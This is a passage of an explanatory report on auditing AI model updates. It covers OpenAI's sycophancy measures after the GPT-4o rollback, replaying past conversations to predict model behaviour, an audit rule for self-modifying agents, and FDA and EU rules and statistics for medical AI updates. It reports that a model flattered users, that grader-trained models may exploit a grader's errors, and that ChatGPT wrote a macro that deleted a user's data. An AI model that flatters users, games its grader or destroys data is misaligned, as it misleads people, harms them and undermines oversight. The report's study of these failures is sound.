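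Tab's data has a similar gap, because users can't accept a suggestion that the model doesn't show. If the model wrongly estimates that users have a 10% chance of accepting a suggestion and always withholds it, no new data will correct the estimate. The random variation in policy gradient training helps only if the model sometimes shows such suggestions.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model's release, even if A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and describe known limitations in its release notes. It had already said it would change how it uses feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction.

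For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of such conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The live results are the stronger evidence, though the system card does not describe an independent grader. If the same grader was used for both training and measurement, part of the gain could come from answers that exploit the grader's errors.

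In October 2025, OpenAI added more test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Measuring different topics separately also matters. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by Willison.

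OpenAI also uses model judges to look for failures that its tests don't cover. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. The problem became clear only when the user complained about the lost data.

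OpenAI does not use users' moods as a training target in this work, which avoids rewarding the model for pleasing people. But searching for worsening moods is a poor way to find flattery, since flattered users may stay happy. Finding flattery requires testing directly for sycophancy or sampling conversations that went well.

### Replaying recent conversations

OpenAI can estimate how a new model will behave before releasing it by replaying recent conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last answer, having the new model write a replacement and checking that for unwanted behaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed.

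*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, registered before the model's release. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across all the models studied, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times greater.

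The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI therefore still tests models on difficult cases. In September 2026, it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on challenging requests from real use and from human testers.

Replay also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. A more capable model may attract harder questions, and a flattering one may encourage people to confide in it. Using the most recent conversations reduces this error but can't remove it, because none of them were with the new model. The method also replays only one answer at a time. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating longer exchanges, but a single answer can't show how weeks of flattery affect a user.

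### Auditing an update before adopting it

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a stricter test for systems that modify themselves. It works as follows:

1. The team freezes the proposed update and sets the pass marks in advance.
2. It tests the old and new versions on the same fresh cases, which nobody used to develop the update.
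3. The update must improve at least one main measure by a worthwhile amount. On protected measures, it must not fall more than a set amount below a fixed earlier version.
4. It must also pass mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools it can use.
5. The team releases it to a small share of traffic and adopts it only if it meets limits set beforehand.

Comparing each update with a fixed version prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. If the team replaces that version, it must test the replacement against its predecessor, and the losses allowed at each step add up. If five replacements may each lose 0.02 and a final update may lose 0.03, performance could end up 0.13 below the original. Manufacturers can agree on comparable limits with regulators before they update a medical device.

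The method also allows for a grader that overrates the update. On a separate sample, the team compares the everyday grader with a more trusted one, such as experts who don't know which version they are grading. The update passes a main measure only if

observed gain − margin for chance − upper limit on the grader's bias ≥ required gain

Suppose the grader reports a gain of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second sample suggests it overstates gains by 0.04. If there are three measures and a total error allowance of 5%, then with 20,000 audit cases and 80,000 for checking the grader, each estimate has a margin of 0.023 for the first update in a series. The gain is then at least 0.15 − 0.023 − (0.04 + 0.023) = 0.064, which is enough to pass if the required gain is 0.05. For the GPT-4o update, the everyday grader could have been users' ratings and the trusted one OpenAI's expert testers.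 A large gap between them would then have counted against the release, rather than being left to judgement.

Lonkar has tried the method only in simulations. When the grader overstated gains by 0.25, a rule that ignored this error accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates. The corrected rule accepted no harmful updates, but with only 5,000 cases in each sample, it also rejected 24% to 47% of the good ones.

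The required sample grows with each update because the total error allowance must cover all updates. To be nearly certain of accepting an update whose true gain exceeds the required gain by 0.10, a team needs about 85,000 cases per measure for the first update and 232,000 for the hundredth. At one update every five hours, Cursor would reach the hundredth in three weeks. About 186,000 of that update's cases would need the trusted grader, which is impractical if the grader is a person. The method therefore suits less frequent updates, or tasks that software can check reliably.

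The guarantee also fails if the team checks the grader on the wrong cases. In another simulation, harmful updates lowered true performance by 0.10, but the grader overstated their results by 0.25, so the updates appeared to improve performance by 0.15. In the sample used to check the grader, the bias was only 0.05. Subtracting this left an apparent gain of 0.10, and the rule accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 series.

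A later distribution shift can make a correct audit misleading. Suppose an update raises success by ten points on coding questions and lowers it by ten on personal advice. If 80% of the audit cases are about coding and the rest are about personal advice, the average gain is six points. If personal advice later grows to 60% of use, the same update lowers average success by two points. OpenAI saw a shift of this kind in 2025, when it found people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Lonkar suggests suspending automatic adoption after such a shift and collecting new audit cases. A team that made personal advice a protected measure from the start would have caught the ten-point loss before release.

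## Medical device rules: setting acceptable limits before an update

A company that audits its own updates, as Lonkar proposes, can also change the criteria those updates must meet, but makers of medical devices have less freedom. In the United States, they generally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can be such a change. Since December 2022, federal law has let them make such changes without a new submission if they follow a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised.

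### What a change plan contains

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has the same three parts as FDA's 2024 version:

- a description of the planned changes, including how the changed device should perform
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will limit the risks

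Suppose a maker of sepsis software plans to retrain its model twice a year. Its protocol could require each new version to reach a sensitivity of 0.70 on records from hospitals that supplied no training data. If a version reaches 0.72, the maker can release it without a new submission, as long as the maker follows the rest of the protocol and documents the change.

Under the plan, the maker can't release a version that reaches 0.69. It can keep the old version in use, because FDA does not treat a decision to skip a planned change as a deviation. If the maker released the failed version anyway, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA could seek to have it seized.

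A plan can cover both automatic software updates and updates that people approve, but only changes included in the description. If the plan covered only adults and the maker wanted to extend the model to children, the maker would have to assess that change under the ordinary rules.

The law also limits how far small losses in safety or effectiveness can add up. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is as safe and effective as an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

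### When the device stays the same and the patients change

A change plan governs updates, so it offers little protection if performance drops in a model the maker has not updated. FDA's database of adverse events does not solve this problem. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 reports on AI devices, which found that a gradual shift in the data does not count as a reportable event.

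In September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure performance in use, including which metrics people use, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they define degradation (*Request For Public Comment*, 2025). These questions cover much the same gaps that NIST's workshops had identified. The request set no policy, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

FDA has since asked more questions, including about monitoring after release, in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

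Firmer guidance exists only as a draft from January 2025. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft recommends that makers generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the FDA listed finishing that guidance among its priorities for the next 12 months.

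### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data after release, throughout a system's lifetime. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and let the provider check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must also write a monitoring plan. Device makers can build the new monitoring into the surveillance they already carry out under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation.

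The original Act required the European Commission to set out a template for the plan by 2 February 2026. In November 2025, the Commission instead proposed dropping the harmonised plan to give providers more flexibility. The proposal was part of a package of amendments that appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final package differs from the proposal on other points, so the proposal alone does not show what happened to the template.

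The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, such as medical devices. However, Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the provisions on post-market monitoring as in force since 2 August 2026. Both sources can be right if Article 72 already formally applies but has little practical effect because the requirements that providers must check do not apply yet.

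The duties for medical devices may change again before 2028. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission can limit the AI Act where a sector's own law has similar requirements.

### Who chooses the metric and the threshold

| | US change plan | Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No, the maker can submit each change instead | Yes, for high-risk systems |
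| What does it govern? | Planned updates | Performance throughout the system's lifetime |
| Who chooses the metric and limit? | The maker proposes them and FDA reviews them | The maker, within the Act's general requirements |
| What if performance is too low? | The maker can't release the update under the plan | The maker must correct a system that no longer meets the Act's requirements |

Neither regime sets a numerical limit. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and FDA leaves the acceptance criteria to each plan. This is reasonable because a missed case matters more for some illnesses than for others. But two makers of sepsis software could choose different measures and limits, so a hospital could not tell from their compliance which product worked better.

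*Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes that regulators require makers to show continuously that calibration and other measures of risk stay within set bounds. Someone would still have to choose those bounds. Systems well inside them could be reviewed less often.

### How AEGIS turns limits into decisions

Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to show how a device maker could turn such rules into software. They tested it on a research model for sepsis, using public data from the PhysioNet 2019 challenge. No hospital used the model, and it could not have given early warnings, because its inputs summarised each patient's whole stay in intensive care.

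The researchers set aside 4,067 of one hospital's 20,336 patients as a fixed test set. They then assessed 11 versions of the model, adding new records to the training data each time after the first. For each new version, AEGIS runs these main checks in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Reject the version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
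3. Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

The drift score is the share of 34 inputs whose distribution in the newest batch of patients differs significantly from the reference data, based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests corrected for multiple comparisons.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. It goes off if that version's sensitivity on the new batch is below 0.65 or clearly lower than on the fixed test set, or if the drift score is above 0.90. Checking the first two conditions requires known outcomes, which hospitals often get late.

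The floor of 0.65 matches the sensitivity that published reviews report for standard early warning scores. The researchers describe all their thresholds as illustrative and say that a real product would need a formal hazard analysis.

| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (first version) | 0.723 | 0 | Approve |
| 1 to 5 | Same hospital | 0.742 to 0.753 | 0 | Approve |
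| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.41 | Approve conditionally |
| 7 | Same hospital as at first | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital as at first | 0.824 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and inputs | 0.428 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

The researchers designed the last five batches to produce particular decisions. The results therefore show that the software follows most of its rules, but provide little evidence of how it would handle an unplanned change.

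### One update approved and one sent for review

Version 5 had a sensitivity of 0.753 and a specificity of 0.929. It cleared the floor and the review thresholds, and its sensitivity was 0.030 above the first version's. None of the inputs had drifted, so AEGIS approved it. If an authorised change plan had contained the same criteria, the maker could have released this version without a new submission.

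Version 7 also scored above the minimum of 0.65 and the review threshold of 0.66, but its sensitivity was 0.021 below the first version's 0.723. The rules allow a drop of only 0.015, so AEGIS sent it for clinical review.

That decision depended on a few patients. About 8.8% of patients in the original training data had sepsis. If the test set had the same rate, it contained about 357 sepsis patients, and version 7 missed seven or eight more of them than the first version did, while the limit allows five. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, only 59% of the samples led to the same decision.

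The researchers attribute the drop to records from the second hospital, which had entered the training data one round earlier. But versions 6 and 7 had the same AUROC, 0.922, while specificity rose from 0.881 to 0.950. Version 7 therefore ranked patients about as well as version 6, but its cut-off had moved so that it flagged fewer of them.

Even the rejected version 10 had an AUROC of 0.912. Its training data included sepsis patients wrongly labelled as healthy, which ruined the cut-off but barely affected how the model ranked patients. A maker that used only AUROC, with the researchers' own minimum of 0.70, would have approved all 11 versions. Letting the maker choose the metric can therefore matter more than letting it choose the threshold.

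Rejecting version 10 also left the corrupted data in the training set, because in this experiment AEGIS added every batch regardless of the decision. Corrupted records would have made up about half of the next version's training data.

### A worse version that passed

Version 8's sensitivity was 0.697, below version 7's 0.702 and 0.026 below the first version's. Under the second check, it should have gone to clinical review, but AEGIS approved it because the alarm for the version in use had gone off, which suspends the comparison with the first version. This exception is missing from the article's list of rules but appears in its comparison with simpler versions of AEGIS.

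Afdideh and colleagues argue that problems with the current version strengthen the case for releasing a new one. That is reasonable if the new version performs better on the patients who triggered the alarm. But version 8 was approved using the old test set, so the hundred extreme records in the newest batch did not affect whether 0.697 was good enough. A clinical review could have compared the old and new versions on the new patients before release.

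The drift bands have another gap, between 0.70 and 0.90, which the researchers left deliberately to stop decisions from switching back and forth. A drift score of 0.50 leads to conditional approval, but under the listed rules a score of 0.80 leads to full approval with no drift alarm. A version can therefore face less scrutiny when more of its inputs have drifted.

The drift score also depends on batch size. In a separate test on real data from the second hospital, the average score was 0.15 for batches of 100 patients, 0.40 for 500 and 0.54 for 1,000, even though the difference between the hospitals did not change. The score reached the 0.30 threshold in 11% of batches of 200 and in all batches of 500. No batch reached 0.90, so moving the model to the second hospital would not have set off the drift alarm.

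### How often a fixed floor gives the wrong answer

The floor of 0.65 applies to measured sensitivity, which varies by chance. The table gives the binomial probability of a result below the floor.

| True sensitivity | With 100 sepsis cases | With 1,000 sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 0.64 | 54% | 73% |
| 0.66 | 37% | 24% |
| 0.67 | 29% | 8% |
| 0.70 | 12% | 0.03% |

With 100 cases, a model with a true sensitivity of 0.66 wrongly falls below the floor more than a third of the time, and a model at 0.64 wrongly passes almost half the time. Using 1,000 cases helps a lot at 0.70 but much less at 0.66, because 0.66 is so close to the floor.

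Only patients with sepsis count towards these samples, so at a sepsis rate of 8.8%, 1,000 cases require about 11,400 patients. Afdideh and colleagues consider their 4,067 test patients enough for simple thresholds and recommend confidence intervals for samples below about 500. But their estimate of sensitivity uses only the patients with sepsis, who number about 357.

Repeated checks make an acceptable model more likely to fail at least once. If a hospital checks a model with a true sensitivity of 0.67 every month, using 100 new cases each time, the chance of at least one result below a limit of 0.65 in a year is 98%. With 1,000 new cases a month, the chance is still 65%. Reusing one fixed test set avoids this accumulation, but if the set contains unusually difficult cases, every version will score too low.

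### Strict limits and the cost of stopping

A strict limit prevents anyone from explaining away a bad result afterwards. OpenAI had no such limit on flattery when it released its GPT-4o update.

The harm from wrongly failing a model depends on what the limit controls. If a maker wrongly rejects an update, the hospital usually keeps the previous version and loses only the improvement. But a hospital that wrongly switches off a model in use may have nothing to replace it. If that model had a sensitivity of 0.67, it would have flagged 67 of the next 100 sepsis patients, although staff would have recognised many of them anyway.

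The two decisions therefore call for different standards of evidence. A rule for updates could require the maker to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 0.65. The new version would have to detect at least 74 of 100 cases, or 676 of 1,000. A version with a true sensitivity of 0.70 would pass 22% of the time with 100 cases and 95% of the time with 1,000. The rule would protect patients from poor updates and give makers a reason to collect enough data.

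A hospital could switch off a deployed model automatically only when it has 95% confidence that the model's sensitivity is below 0.65, which would mean 56 or fewer detections in 100 cases. But if true sensitivity had fallen to 0.60, a single check of 100 cases would trigger the shutoff only 24% of the time. If the model detects 57 to 64 cases, staff should therefore leave it on while they review recent cases and collect more. They should act on an obviously dangerous fault without waiting for these counts.

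### What a fixed test set cannot show after a shift

A fixed test set makes versions easy to compare, but the results apply only to the patients in the set. As with Lonkar's audits, the results can mislead if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model detects 75% of sepsis cases that begin with pneumonia and 50% of those that begin after surgery. If surgical cases rise from a tenth of cases to half, sensitivity drops from 0.725 to 0.625, which is below the floor, but a test set with the old mix still gives 0.725.

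An update that suits the new patients can also score worse on a fixed test set. In a second experiment, AEGIS governed a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. The test set came from 200 patients scanned after treatment, while the later training data came from patients scanned before surgery. The overlap between the model's outlines and experts', on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.84 to 0.93 on successive batches of scans from before surgery. On the test set, it fell from a peak of 0.742 to 0.707.

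AEGIS rejected all five versions after the peak, because its rule for this model allowed no loss compared with the last approved version. The researchers see this as a correct response to a worsening model, and it was correct for patients scanned after treatment. But a hospital that scanned patients only before surgery might have preferred one of the rejected versions.

Allowing a small loss would not have solved the problem, because each approval lowers the standard for the next. With a tolerance of 0.019, AEGIS would have approved all five versions, and overlap on the test set would have ended at 0.698, a total loss of 0.044. If the hospital treats both groups, the maker could instead set a separate limit for each group, measured against a fixed earlier version, and add recent scans to the test data as the patients change.
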